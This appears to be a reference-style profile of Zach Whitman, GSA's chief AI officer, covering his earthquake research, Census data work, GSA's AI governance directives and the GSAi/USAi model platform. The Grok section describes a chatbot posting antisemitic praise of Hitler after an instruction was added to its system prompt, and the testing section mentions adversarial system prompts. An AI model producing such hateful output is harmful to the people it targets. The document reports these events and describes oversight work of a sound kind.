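# Zach Whitman: career and work as Chief AI Officer of the US General Services Administration

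## From disaster research to federal data: Whitman's career before 2023

Zach Whitman is a data scientist who has worked in the US federal government since about 2016, first at the Census Bureau and then at the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA runs federal buildings through its Public Buildings Service, buys goods and services for other agencies through its Federal Acquisition Service, and provides agencies with shared technology. Both services got new heads in November 2026, according to Federal News Network's *GSA fills two key leadership positions* (2026).

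Whitman joined GSA in July 2023 as chief data scientist, and in November 2023 he also became its chief AI officer. A chief data scientist oversees how an agency organises and analyses its data. A chief AI officer is responsible for the agency's use of AI, including its inventory of AI systems, its risk controls and its strategy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues memoranda on how federal agencies should carry out presidential policy, sets the detailed rules for the second job. Whitman considers the two jobs a natural pair because AI is of little use without good data. He made that point in *Power of AI* (2024), an episode of GSA's podcast. The episode also contains the fullest public account of his career, which began with work on earthquakes.

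### Disaster research in New Zealand

Whitman studied geology as an undergraduate at Colgate University, then earned a doctorate in hazard and disaster management at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, according to Constellation Research's *Zach Whitman*. He was still a doctoral researcher in May 2013, and the dates of his later jobs suggest he finished soon afterwards.

Researchers in this field study how physical events affect the people nearby. On the podcast, Whitman gave the example of studying how an earthquake affects a community socially and economically, and how the community could prepare better. He used geospatial statistics, forecasting models and event prediction. In geospatial statistics, an analyst ties each household or business to a point on the map, then checks how losses vary with the strength of the shaking, the type of soil or the distance from the fault. With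 a forecasting model, the analyst can then estimate where losses would fall in a future earthquake.

Whitman's published papers deal mostly with the first half of that, measuring what had happened. On 4 September 2010, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Darfield, about 40 kilometres west of Christchurch, on a previously unknown fault. DataIQ's *Zach Whitman, Chief Data Officer, US Census Bureau* (2023) confirms that the federal official is the man who did this research, stating that he coordinated research objectives straight after the earthquake and analysed how the ground had shifted where wet soil had turned liquid. The initials on one of the papers, Z. R., also match the full name on his Census Bureau slides.

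Whitman, Stevenson and colleagues (2014) reported the broader of two studies in *Organisational resilience following the Darfield earthquake of 2010*. They contacted 869 businesses and other organisations, and 376 responded. They sampled at random within ten groups, some defined by industry, such as trucking and hospitality, and others by location, such as the central business districts of Christchurch and of Kaiapoi, a smaller town nearby. They sent or dropped off a questionnaire, then telephoned. The fieldwork ended on 18 February 2011, four days before a magnitude 6.3 aftershock did much worse damage to Christchurch, so the survey is one of the few records of the first earthquake's effects alone.

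Four in five respondents said the earthquake had affected them. Nearly two-thirds of those had to close, typically for a few days. The most common reason, cited by 58 per cent, was waiting for a structural assessment of their building. Each affected organisation also rated a list of possible disruptions from 0 ("not at all disruptive") to 3 ("very disruptive"), and the researchers converted each group's average into a percentage of the maximum score.

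| Group | Share of all respondents that closed | Disruption score: structural damage to own building | Disruption score: damage to or closure of nearby organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch business district | 88% | 31% | 64% |
| Kaiapoi business district | 78% | 46% | 83% |
| Hospitality | 88% | 16% | 52% |
| Trucking | 21% | 15% | 12% |
| Farms | 3% | 38% | 17% |

In the two town centres, trouble at neighbouring premises disrupted businesses more than damage to their own. Some businesses with no structural damage had to close because they stood next to an unsafe building or inside a cordon. The New Zealand Treasury had put the commercial loss at about NZ$0.75 billion. Whitman and his co-authors objected that this estimate was based on the assumption that losses fell mainly on organisations in damaged areas, and that it left out lost customers and broken supply chains. They acknowledged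 that the answers to their own survey were mostly subjective and did not establish what state each organisation had been in before the earthquake. The survey is therefore better evidence of which disruptions mattered most than of how much money they cost.

The farms needed their own study because a farm cannot really close when cows still have to be milked. In *Rural organizational impacts, mitigation strategies, and resilience to the 2010 Darfield earthquake*, Whitman, Wilson and colleagues (2013) compared 56 farms with 22 other rural organisations four months after the earthquake. Farmers most often reported losing electricity and water, and their greatest challenge was stress. The other organisations worried more about cash flow. Farmers in the areas of strongest shaking found their neighbours the most helpful, while the other organisations turned to lenders or insurers and hardly used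 their neighbours. The comparison is rough because it included only 22 non-farm organisations, but the two groups clearly coped in different ways.

Whitman kept following the farms. In a university press release, published by Scoop as *UC Research Finds Canterbury Farmers Stressed* (2013), he said that reports of stress as the greatest challenge had doubled between October 2010 and June 2012. Pasture and animals were mostly unharmed. By 2012 the earthquake was having little effect on the farms' finances, so they would have seemed to have recovered if judged by income alone.

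### Consulting at Deloitte

After his doctorate, Whitman spent three years at the consulting firm Deloitte, where he was a senior associate, according to DataIQ. He worked in its small advanced analytics practice, mainly on problems in which place and time mattered. The practice moved from one federal agency to the next, taking on a narrow problem each time. Whitman worked hands-on with AI during this period. Once he entered government, according to FedScoop's *Zach Whitman*, he dealt with it as a manager.

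Whitman liked the variety of the engagements but not how short they were. The team would analyse a problem and leave a few months later, before anyone knew the outcome. He told the GSA podcast that he "was always hungry to see things through".

His other frustration was with the data. He found that in both public and commercial projects, the quality of the answer often depended on what data existed, and the main source was government. He gave the example of an analyst choosing the best sites for a cell tower network, who needs to know which buildings and other structures could carry the equipment and usually has to get that from state or municipal records. If the records are missing or poor, the analyst cannot make a good prediction. Whitman said he had seen investments in certain communities fail to go ahead for that reason, and that this "really lit a fire under me".

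He named no community or client, so there is no way to tell how often it happened. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a planner choosing between two towns will find it easier to justify spending in the one with good records, whatever the other needs.

### Opening up census data

Whitman's spatial work kept bringing him into contact with the Census Bureau, which holds data on the country's people, households and economy. The bureau was redesigning how it gets finished statistics to the public. Whitman saw a chance to address what he called his "pet peeve", that the government had excellent information which was not reaching people, so he joined and stayed for about seven years.

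The programme he worked on was called the Center for Enterprise Dissemination Services and Consumer Innovation, or CEDSCI. Its main product was data.census.gov, a website to replace the older American FactFinder. In June 2017 Whitman described the old site's problems in Federal News Network's *Census Bureau’s new data site offering a ‘Google-type’ approach for users*. The bureau had published more than a trillion estimates, in tables whose names meant little to outsiders. People had to learn a good deal about the bureau before they could use its data, and they went back and forth between sites. Some picked a number that looked right but did not fit their question, and went away misinformed. This mistake is easy to make because the American Community Survey, the bureau's large yearly household survey, comes out in one-year and five-year versions, and a newcomer has no reason to know which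 one to use.

His team's answer was a single search box modelled on Google's. Experts could type in a table's code, and anyone else could type something like "I want to know the average commute time in Maryland". For that to work, the software had to recognise Maryland as a place and commuting as a subject, then match both to the right table, whatever words the bureau itself used. This was hard to get right, and Whitman's slides for data users, *CEDSCI*, still listed better recognition of names, better handling of ambiguous terms and a store of synonyms as things to do.

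The team also wanted to connect tables to maps. Whitman had noticed that people who knew geographic data tended not to know statistical tables, and vice versa. The new site was supposed to let users find a table, turn it into a map just as easily, and choose the areas to cover.

Whitman's *Quick CEDSCI overview* described the team's plan to send all the website's data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one computer program request data from another. Outside developers could then build their own tools on the bureau's data. In 2017 Whitman had given tight budgets as one reason for this approach, saying the bureau could put its effort where others would be able to "take it and run". Under the new arrangement, his team stopped creating content itself and relied on expertise further up the chain, which made the data more consistent but the work slower and harder to coordinate.

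The team released new code about every 40 days and asked users for feedback, starting with the heaviest users of American FactFinder. Whitman said it began with them because the team had strict orders to match the old site's standards and already knew that casual users did not much like the old site. Some of the replies were harsh. Whitman's *CEDSCI* slides quote one user who could not find tables or export them to Excel, preferred the previous version and called the new one "a total mess". Excel export went on the list of planned improvements. The later overview slides still listed exports, filters and search as needing work.

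The bureau had made the switch by July 2020, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Modernizing How We Get You the Data* (2020). It later redesigned the site, adding a new landing page and more map functions, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Redesigned data.census.gov is Here*. In 2022 the trade publication FedScoop gave Whitman an award as an up-and-coming leader, and Mitchell (2022), in *Zachary Whitman*, fairly credited him with basing improvements on research and user feedback. The award is not evidence that people now find the right figure more often than they did on American FactFinder.

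Sources disagree about Whitman's job title at the bureau. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and Constellation Research both say he was its chief data officer for more than seven years, while DataIQ said in 2023 that he had held the post for five. The U.S. Census Bureau's *How is the Census Bureau Implementing the Evidence Act?* lists the officials the bureau designated under that 2018 law on the government's use of data. It names Ron Jarmin, the deputy director, as chief data officer, and Whitman as open data ombudsman and program manager of CEDSCI. The bureau last revised the page in February 2024, seven months after Whitman left, so it does not show when either man took up his role.

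However, Whitman also used the title himself, signing his slides "CDO", and Federal News Network was already using it in 2017. On the GSA podcast he claimed only seven years on the dissemination team. He probably went by chief data officer in his dissemination work from 2017 at the latest, while Jarmin probably held the formal post under the Act. The phrase "over seven years" probably refers to Whitman's whole time at the bureau.

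### The move to GSA

Whitman left for GSA in July 2023. He says he wanted to try what he had learned at a statistical agency on a wider range of problems. GSA deals with property, purchasing and technology, which he described as "fodder for any kind of data scientist". He also presents the move as part of the effort that took him to the Census Bureau, where he hoped to fix from the inside the poor access to public data that had held back his research.

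According to Constellation Research, Whitman's new job included working with GSA's Data Analytics Center of Excellence, which helps other agencies modernise their data systems and move them to the cloud. GSA had data problems of its own. Its chief information officer, David Shive, said in Federal News Network's *How GSA is delivering new IT capabilities faster than ever* (2024) that Whitman had been working on the agency's internal data since about the middle of 2023. Shive called him "our chief data officer", so people at GSA also used the title loosely. Shive considered poor data one of the biggest barriers to a successful technology program, especially one that uses AI, because a system that draws on bad data will produce false answers.

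## How he became chief AI officer and what the office requires

GSA had no chief AI officer when it hired Whitman in July 2023. He recalled on the GSA podcast that the role was then called "responsible AI official" and involved making sure the agency adopted AI responsibly. That title probably comes from a December 2020 executive order that required each agency to pick an official to carry out a set of principles for trustworthy AI.

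President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the position of chief AI officer at federal agencies. According to MeriTalk, the officers would be the senior advisers on AI to their agencies' leaders, and agencies had to choose them within 60 days of OMB finishing its guidance. GSA announced Whitman's appointment on 29 November 2023, when the guidance was still a draft open for comment until 5 December. OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, in March 2024.

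Laura Stanton, who ran GSA's technology purchasing category, made the announcement in a blog post. She told the new officers that they would compile inventories, assess performance and make sure projects complied with the law, including on privacy and civil rights. They would also remove barriers to AI and might build prototypes.

### What M-24-10 required and what changed in 2025

Under M-24-10, agencies had to publish a plan for complying with the memorandum, list their uses of AI and share the AI code they had written themselves. They also had to apply minimum safeguards to any AI that was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", unless the chief AI officer waived one. According to GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2024), the agency responded by setting up two bodies and issuing directive 2185.1A on 7 June 2024, which replaced an earlier policy that covered only generative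 AI.

The AI Governance Board consisted of senior executives. The deputy administrator, GSA's second-in-command, chaired it, and Whitman co-chaired. The board set limits on risk and made the final decision on every rights-impacting or safety-impacting use. Below it, Whitman chaired the AI Safety Team, which reviewed all proposals. He assigned each proposal a "steward" from the team. The steward had to summarise it in their own words and present it to the others, a simple check on whether anyone besides the applicant understood what the system would do.

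Whitman said on the GSA podcast that he wanted lawyers, finance staff and the business lines involved because the reviewers' job was to ask "should it do the thing", not whether the tool could. He also wanted ordinary employees to be able to propose uses from their own work.

The Trump administration replaced these rules on 3 April 2025. As director of OMB, Vought issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), on using AI. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying it. According to a White House summary in the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, the two policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration". Whitman put it more mildly, saying that the change of administration had shifted priorities towards speed, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA Positions Itself as a Federal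 AI ‘Enabler,’ CAIO Says*.

The office changed less than the White House summary suggests. Agencies still had to have a chief AI officer, and *White House mandates AI leadership at federal agencies* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that they had 60 days to appoint one. They also kept their governance boards, inventories, minimum safeguards and waivers. M-25-21's main change to the risk rules was to merge the two old categories into one, "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

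M-25-22 gave the chief AI officer more purchasing duties. Directive 2185.1B, which GSA (2025) signed on 4 November 2025, requires the officer to ensure that AI purchases follow the memorandum's rules on choosing vendors, protecting privacy, moving data elsewhere and connecting with other systems. The last two matter because an agency that cannot get its data out of a product will struggle to change suppliers.

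The new emphasis is clearest in the role of GSA's AI reviewers, who now have some responsibility for spreading AI as well as reviewing it. In 2024, the AI Safety Team was to focus on finding risks, managing security concerns and conducting internal audits. Under Whitman's later *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025), the reviewers are also to find opportunities to use AI, invest in American-developed products and foster talent.

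### Today's two bodies

The current arrangement comes directly from the 2024 one, although the names have changed several times. "SI" in the last row stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies have had to use instead of "AI" since September 2026.

| Document | Executive board | Reviewing body |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance plan, September 2024 | AI Governance Board | AI Safety Team |
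| Directive 2185.1B, November 2025 | EDGE Board | AI Safety Team |
| Whitman's plan of September 2025, as it stood in May 2026 | EDGE Board | AI Oversight Committee |
| GSA web page, October 2026 | SI Governance Board | SI Oversight Committee |

The Evidence-Based Data Governance Executive (EDGE) Board handles data as well as AI, so it also sets and funds GSA's data priorities. It has 20 listed members besides its chairs, up from 18 in 2024. The list now includes the heads of administrative services, government-wide policy and mission assurance, and no longer includes the chief customer officer.

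The AI Oversight Committee draws on ten offices, including civil rights, the general counsel and both of GSA's main services. It is almost certainly the AI Safety Team under a new name. An earlier version of the plan, GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025), and the November directive both used the old name, so GSA probably renamed the team between then and May 2026 and edited the plan to match.

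Whitman's plan contradicts itself about who chairs the board. One passage names the chief AI officer as chair of both bodies, but the next line makes the chief data officer and the deputy administrator co-chairs of the board. A later section names the deputy administrator as chair and Whitman, who is both chief data officer and chief AI officer, as co-chair. The November directive is also inconsistent. It tells the chief AI officer to chair the board, then calls the same person its co-chair. Most likely, the deputy administrator chairs and Whitman co-chairs, as in 2024. It would be better for GSA to settle this, because the board is supposed to check Whitman's decisions, which is easier if someone senior to him is in charge.

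### An example: face matching at Login.gov

GSA runs Login.gov, a service the public uses to sign in to federal websites. It can confirm someone's identity by comparing a photograph of their face with the one on their identity document. Whitman's plan lists this as a high-impact use but does not describe how GSA reviewed it. The steps below therefore only illustrate how the rules in the plan and the November directive would apply.

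1. The system owner, the official responsible for the software, registers the use with the committee, and a senior executive sponsors it. GSA also asks every office for its uses of AI once a year, and checks software requests and security approvals for any that it has missed.
2. The committee assesses the proposal with a risk rubric, which it bases on the limits set by the EDGE Board. Face matching presumably counts as high-impact because a wrong result can keep someone out of an account they need.
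3. The owner completes an AI impact statement. It has to consider how people could audit the system's decisions or contest them.
4. The owner submits a plan for testing the system in realistic conditions. For Login.gov that would mean ordinary phone pictures and worn identity cards, and not only clean portraits.
5. The chief AI officer, or someone he designates, carries out an independent evaluation. He also has to approve any system that is going into regular use.
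6. The EDGE Board makes the final decision. The system also needs a security authorisation and a privacy assessment before it can go live.

The plan sets further requirements for "higher-impact" AI, a term it doesn't define. These include checking for bias against legally protected groups, testing with real users, telling people when a decision has gone against them and, where practicable, letting them opt out. The list closely resembles the extra safeguards that M-24-10 required for rights-impacting AI, so GSA probably carried it over. Face matching would be an obvious candidate for the "higher-impact" category, since the plan mentions the need to prevent algorithmic discrimination at Login.gov. In 2024, Whitman discussed on the podcast GSA's research into whether face-matching software performs differently for different demographic groups.

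A research trial of face matching would be exempt from all this, as would an evaluation of a vendor's product that GSA was only considering buying. The exemptions are reasonable as long as a trial does not become a service the public depends on.

#### After launch

Once the system is running, the owner must monitor it, with set thresholds at which a person reviews it. Staff who work with it need training, and GSA must tell the public in plain language that it is using AI. The owner must register the system again every year and submit it for a new assessment immediately after a security or privacy incident.

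It is hard to know how well the monitoring works. According to Whitman's plan, automated alerts are already in place, but GSA is still "developing a strategy" to increase its capacity to monitor how AI systems behave. Bill English, the chief AI officer of GSA's inspector general, argued in July 2026 that annual assessments are no longer enough for systems that can change significantly within weeks (Bordoloi, 2026, *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says*). A supplier could update a face-matching model several times between yearly registrations. GSA's rules partly cover this, because the November directive also requires owners to register significant modifications, but this works only if the owner notices that a change is significant.

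#### Waivers and shutdown

If Login.gov's staff thought that publicly explaining how the matching works would help fraudsters, they could ask Whitman and the EDGE Board to waive the requirement to publish an explanation. They would have to supply a written risk assessment. A waiver is available if meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The second ground is looser, because an office that badly wants a system will tend to think of it as critical.

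GSA must report any waiver to OMB within 30 days and reassess it each year, and Whitman can revoke it. As of the plan's date, 30 September 2025, GSA had not issued any waivers.

If Login.gov's face matching broke the rules after launch, the EDGE Board and the chief information officer's staff would order it shut down. GSA would cut off access, then secure, keep or destroy its data as the law required. An incident team would manage the shutdown and review what went wrong.

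### Can one official promote AI and also judge it?

Under the November directive, the chief AI officer's first duty is to know about and "promote the responsible and innovative use of AI technologies" across GSA. The same person evaluates high-impact systems, approves systems for regular use, handles waiver requests and helps run the board that makes the final decisions. An official judged partly by how much AI the agency adopts has a reason to be lenient with a promising system, even without meaning to.

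OMB did not require this arrangement. In the memorandum text released by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, the chief AI officer is responsible for "establishing a process for an independent review" of high-impact uses before the agency accepts the risk. An officer could meet that requirement by assigning the review to someone else. GSA's plan allows a designee but does not require the designee to come from outside Whitman's office.

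There is still a good case for combining the roles. An official who only says no will hear about projects late, when they are expensive to change, and will have little influence over how people build them. Whitman also has a reason to avoid bad approvals, since a scandal over one system would make it harder to get others adopted. And "independent" can reasonably mean independent of the team that runs the system, which gives Whitman some independence from Login.gov because his data office does not run it.

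He would be much less independent in reviewing AI on GSA's central data platform, because his own staff in the chief data officer's office manage the platform. The plan places no high-impact system there, but the rules would let him evaluate one if it were added.

Several checks help with this, to varying degrees:

- The EDGE Board has to approve every high-impact use, and its members include the general counsel and the heads of privacy and civil rights. However, Whitman co-chairs it, and its other leader may be just as keen on AI. When GSA appointed Michael Lynch deputy administrator in January 2026, it said that one of Lynch's tasks would be to "champion the agencywide artificial intelligence strategy".
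- Security and privacy officials make their own assessments of a system. These are probably the firmest checks, because a system cannot run without a security authorisation. They do not settle whether it treats people fairly.
- OMB hears about waivers, and the public can read the inventory. Both work only after GSA has made its decision.
- Employees have to report a use of AI if they think its owner has failed to register it. The reports go to the reviewing team, which itself reports to Whitman.
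- The inspector general's office is independent, and the directive applies to it only where that is compatible with its independence. It can investigate, but it does not routinely test systems before launch.

None of these officials has to repeat the technical evaluation. If Whitman or his designee judged a face-matching system's error rates too generously, the board would rely on that judgment. Requiring an evaluator from outside his office for any system the office built or operates would be a simple improvement. The plan does not include the number of proposals the committee or the board has turned down, so readers cannot tell from it how often the checks affect the outcome.

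### The missing directive

Whitman's plan set a deadline of 29 December 2025 for a new directive, 2185.2, titled *Accelerating Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA*. GSA appears never to have issued a directive with that number. Instead, it revised the old directive as 2185.1B on 4 November 2025, which brought its policy into line with M-25-21 and M-25-22 almost two months before the deadline.

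GSA (2026) revised the order again on 11 March 2026, signing 2185.1C to incorporate another OMB memorandum, M-26-04. GSA's website first showed this version under the old title, *Use of Artificial Intelligence at GSA*, and later under the title planned for 2185.2. In substance, then, GSA issued the promised policy as 2185.1C. Because the agency changed the title but not the signature date, citations to GSA's rules are clearer with an access date.

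### The post in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. The order covers websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies do not have to rewrite old ones. The lawyer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not change the definition in federal law, so for now "super intelligence" means exactly the systems the law calls AI, however capable they are.

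GSA had changed its own page by 16 October. *SI governance* now lists a Chief SI Officer, who measures SI performance and oversees the agency's plans, compliance and inventory. These are the chief AI officer's duties under a new title. The page does not name the officer.

The day after the president's order, Konkel (2026) reported in *GSA is losing a key digital modernization leader* that Lynch was leaving the government, so the board may have lost its chair.

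Whitman was still chief AI officer on 30 July 2026, when he appeared under that title at a GSA technology event in Washington, according to FedScoop's *Federal IT leaders to agencies* (2026). Earlier that year, GSA (2026) listed him as both chief AI officer and chief data scientist when it congratulated its winners of the Federal 100, an award for work on government technology. The July headline about a "GSA AI Chief" referred to English, at the inspector general's office, and does not mean that Whitman had been replaced. He may well be the Chief SI Officer now, but the latest dated confirmation that he held the job is from the July event, two months before the title changed.

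## Building GSAi and USAi

GSAi is a chatbot platform GSA released to its own employees in March 2025. USAi is the version it opened to other federal agencies in August 2025 so they could compare AI models before deciding which to buy. Agencies could use USAi for free for about a year, but they now have to pay, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026).

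### How the platform works

GSA pays for commercial models rather than training its own. It gets them through Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex, cloud services that each offer a different selection. Whitman said in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* that GSA happens to have contracts with all three. Many agencies have only one or two such suppliers, he told MeriTalk (2026), which limits the models they can use.

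Staff can type questions into a chatbot and choose which model answers. GSA gives the chatbot standing instructions, known as a system prompt. According to GSA's *API Documentation*, these include avoiding hateful content, not favouring any company or political view, and referring users to appropriate material on law and procurement.

Programmers can use an API instead, for example to run thousands of documents through a model. Requests to every model use much the same format, so a team can switch models by changing little more than a name. The API lacks the chatbot's built-in safeguards, and GSA makes each team responsible for the safety of what it builds. Models from OpenAI and xAI still pass through an Azure filter for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. GSA adds nothing to the providers' own safeguards for models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, so a team that switches to one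 of these from an OpenAI or xAI model could lose the Azure filter without noticing.

Managers get a console that shows what topics staff ask about, how much they are spending and how they handle sensitive information, according to GSA's *Drive strategic decisions with AI usage insights*. Managers can also run GSA's tests on a model or write their own. In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says*, Whitman said that what an agency puts into the tools stays private to that agency. GSA looks at which agencies are using USAi, for what, with how many users and to what effect.

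The usage records are most obviously useful for deciding how to pay vendors, which charge either a flat price per person or a price per token (a short piece of text). In FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025), Whitman described a "crossover point" at which the flat price becomes the better deal.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff and a licence costs $20 a month. Licences for everyone would cost $20,000 a month. If 20 heavy users each use $100 of tokens a month, 330 light users use $1 each and the rest use none, paying by the token would cost $2,330. Buying licences for the 20 heavy users and paying by the token for everyone else would be cheapest, at $730. These prices are invented, but the proportions of heavy and light users match what GSA found among its own staff in spring 2025.

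### GSAi and the job cuts

GSA spent nearly a year trying out public chatbots on non-sensitive tasks before it released its own, according to *Inside GSA’s AI Transformation*. Whitman reported that a well-designed chatbot could help with 70 to 80 per cent of common low-value tasks, such as summarising and drafting. This figure does not measure how much time staff would save.

When GSA announced the tool in March 2025, it said staff had worried about the security and privacy of commercial products. Stephen Ehikian, then the acting administrator, compared the new technology to giving every worker a personal computer. Whitman called the release "a start" and asked staff where the tool fitted into their work.

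The administration was cutting federal jobs at the time, and FedScoop reported anxiety that the government would use AI to replace the people it had lost. At the end of April, GSA had 13,113 employees, of whom 1,661 had agreed to leave under the administration's deferred resignation programme.

GSA's evaluation, the source of those staffing figures, is also the best public evidence on how people used the chatbot. The evaluators analysed logs from the first five weeks and found that 3,959 people, or 35 per cent of the staff who were not leaving, had tried it. Half of these users entered six prompts or fewer. About 9 per cent of staff used it weekly and 2 per cent daily.

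In July, however, Ehikian said nearly half of employees were using GSAi every day, according to FedScoop's *GSA is planning to bring its chatbot to the rest of government*. Use may well have grown, but a rise from 2 per cent to nearly half in under three months would be remarkable, and GSA does not appear to have published logs that support it. Ehikian may have been counting something else, such as everyone who had ever logged in.

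The evaluators also surveyed staff. The benefit users named most often was saving time. The most common complaint, from 52 per cent, was that the chatbot was separate from the software they already worked in, and a third cited inaccurate content. Only 281 people responded, and the survey overrepresented users, since about a quarter of respondents had never used the chatbot, compared with 65 per cent of all staff.

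### Opening the platform to other agencies

Whitman described a plan for a wider version of GSAi at a conference on 31 July 2025. He said agencies were all building the same thing and GSA could save them the work by giving each its own isolated copy of GSAi. GSA launched the wider version, USAi, on 14 August.

GSA (2025) credits the building work to engineers from its Technology Transformation Services, the division that runs Login.gov, and from GSA IT, its internal technology office under David Shive. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* describes two fellows' work on the chatbot. One decided which features to build, and the other stabilised the existing code and made it more accessible.

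Whitman's own role is less clear. He did much of the public explaining and took part in talks with other agencies about what they needed and what they might pay. By his account, he and his colleagues also tested models and took the results to GSA's safety board for a decision. He often says "we built" it, which is a fair way for an official to describe his agency's work but does not mean he engineered it himself. GSA's launch announcement quoted Ehikian, Shive and the head of the Federal Acquisition Service, and did not mention Whitman. GSA's discount deals with AI companies, called OneGov agreements, are separate from USAi, and its Office of IT Products works with the vendors on them.

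Days after the launch, Whitman acknowledged the platform's limits in FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025): "You don't have full control over it." Agencies could not freely choose models, and an agency with an unusual need might wait a long time because GSA would prioritize features that most agencies wanted. He described USAi as support for "the immediate term" and expected the market to take over eventually.

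### How GSA approves a model

Before GSA offers a model on the platform, its staff test the model's whole "family", a group of related models from one company. This testing is separate from the committee's review of each proposed use of AI. In August 2025, Whitman described how the testing worked.

Testers first run a model with no system prompt to see how it behaves by default. They then run it with a normal system prompt, and finally with one that pushes it towards bad behaviour. The tests measure performance as well as harm, and GSA also wants to know whether a model does what its maker advertised. The results go to the safety board, which decides whether the model family meets GSA's standards.

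Testing under a negative prompt is sensible because a model that behaves well by default may behave badly when a prompt pushes it to. Approving whole model families is riskier because a new version can behave differently from the one GSA tested, though it saves work when companies release new versions every few weeks. GSA has not made clear how much it retests each new version.

Agencies can check for themselves by rerunning the tests in the console. In FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*, Whitman said GSA had not recommended how often to rerun them, because any general advice would be "kind of a platitude" until his team understood what an agency was using the model for. That is reasonable for specialised uses, but a small agency with no AI staff would probably benefit from a default schedule.

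### Grok

GSA's handling of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how approval for the platform differs from a purchasing deal. GSA employees met xAI representatives on 4 June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. GSA's leaders were keen. One employee recalled staff asking "Are you sure?" and being told "we gotta have Grok", according to an account in the magazine Wired that The Independent repeated.

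In early July Grok began posting antisemitic messages on Musk's social network, X, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". In a letter to Musk, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Someone had apparently added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologised and blamed a code update.

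That same month, xAI announced that federal agencies could buy Grok through GSA. FedScoop reported that Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch, the current and former senior Democrats on the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Ehikian to demand details. They questioned whether the work with Grok was consistent with federal cybersecurity programmes, and whether GSA was helping Musk's businesses.

Whitman responded to the controversy on 31 July. He said GSA was looking at Grok from a "measurement perspective" and was not trying to deploy it. His staff would test Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to the safety board. He acknowledged that GSA could end up using Grok but declined to speculate. His answer covered GSA's own platform but did not address the Democrats' wider worry that other agencies might adopt Grok through GSA's contracts.

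The purchasing side then changed course twice:

- By mid-August, the federal listing for Grok had disappeared from a reseller's website, and USAi launched without it. Wired's sources believed that GSA had dropped a planned discount deal because of the antisemitic posts. GSA said that leaving a model out was not "a final determination".
- Later that month, GSA's leaders told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the agency's main purchasing schedule, according to Wired's reporting as summarised in Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*.
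- On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have Grok for $0.42 each for 18 months.

Grok had also reached USAi by April 2026, and in November 2026 the API offered Grok 4, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6. If GSA followed the procedure Whitman had described, the safety board must have approved the Grok family in the meantime. GSA does not appear to have published that decision or the test results, so outsiders cannot tell how well Grok did. The reported White House pressure concerned the purchasing schedule, and there is no public evidence that anyone overruled the safety board.

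The July posts are also weaker evidence against Grok on USAi because they apparently came from instructions that xAI had given its chatbot on X, while USAi's chatbot runs on GSA's instructions. They do show how badly Grok could behave under a bad system prompt, which GSA's negative prompt should test. GSA could settle much of the doubt by publishing the results of that test.

### The models then and now

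USAi launched with models from four companies and had added Amazon and Microsoft by December 2025, according to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief says USAi has become like ‘code development’ between agencies*. In the table below, the April 2026 column comes from Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026), and the last column comes from GSA's API documentation.

| Provider | August 2025 | April 2026 | API list, November 2026 |
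|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 10 models, including Claude Opus 5 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 10 models, including GPT 6 Astra |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 3 models, all Gemini Flash |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1 model, Llama 4 Maverick |
| xAI | No | Yes | 3 models, all Grok |
| Amazon | No | Yes | None |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | None |

Amazon's and Microsoft's models may still be available in the chatbot, since the November list covers only the API. Not every agency gets every model on the list.

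The table omits a period in 2026 when USAi did not offer Anthropic's models. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). GSA removed the company from USAi the same day, and its administrator, Edward Forst, made the public statement. A federal court suspended the order on 26 March, and GSA then restored Anthropic's models (GSA, 2026). FedScoop reported that by early September a judge had ruled the attempted ban unlawful.

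USAi's users had no say in this, which is the lack of control Whitman had warned about. But running their own platforms would not have protected them, because the order applied to every agency. They were probably better off on USAi, where they could immediately switch to another company's model.

### From free trial to paid service

GSA's figures for how many agencies use USAi are inconsistent. In early December 2025, a spokesperson said GSA was working with more than 15. Two weeks later, FedTech reported that GSA had rolled the platform out to more than 20. The April 2026 budget request put the number at 15, with others on a waiting list. In June, Michael Lynch, then the deputy administrator, said more than 25 were using it, according to MeriTalk (2026). Officials were probably counting different things, such as agencies that had signed up and agencies whose staff had started using it.

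MeriTalk reported that Lynch planned to add 60 agencies by the end of 2026. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) cites MeriTalk but gives the number as 16. "Sixty" and "sixteen" are easy to confuse in a speech, and it is not clear which Lynch said.

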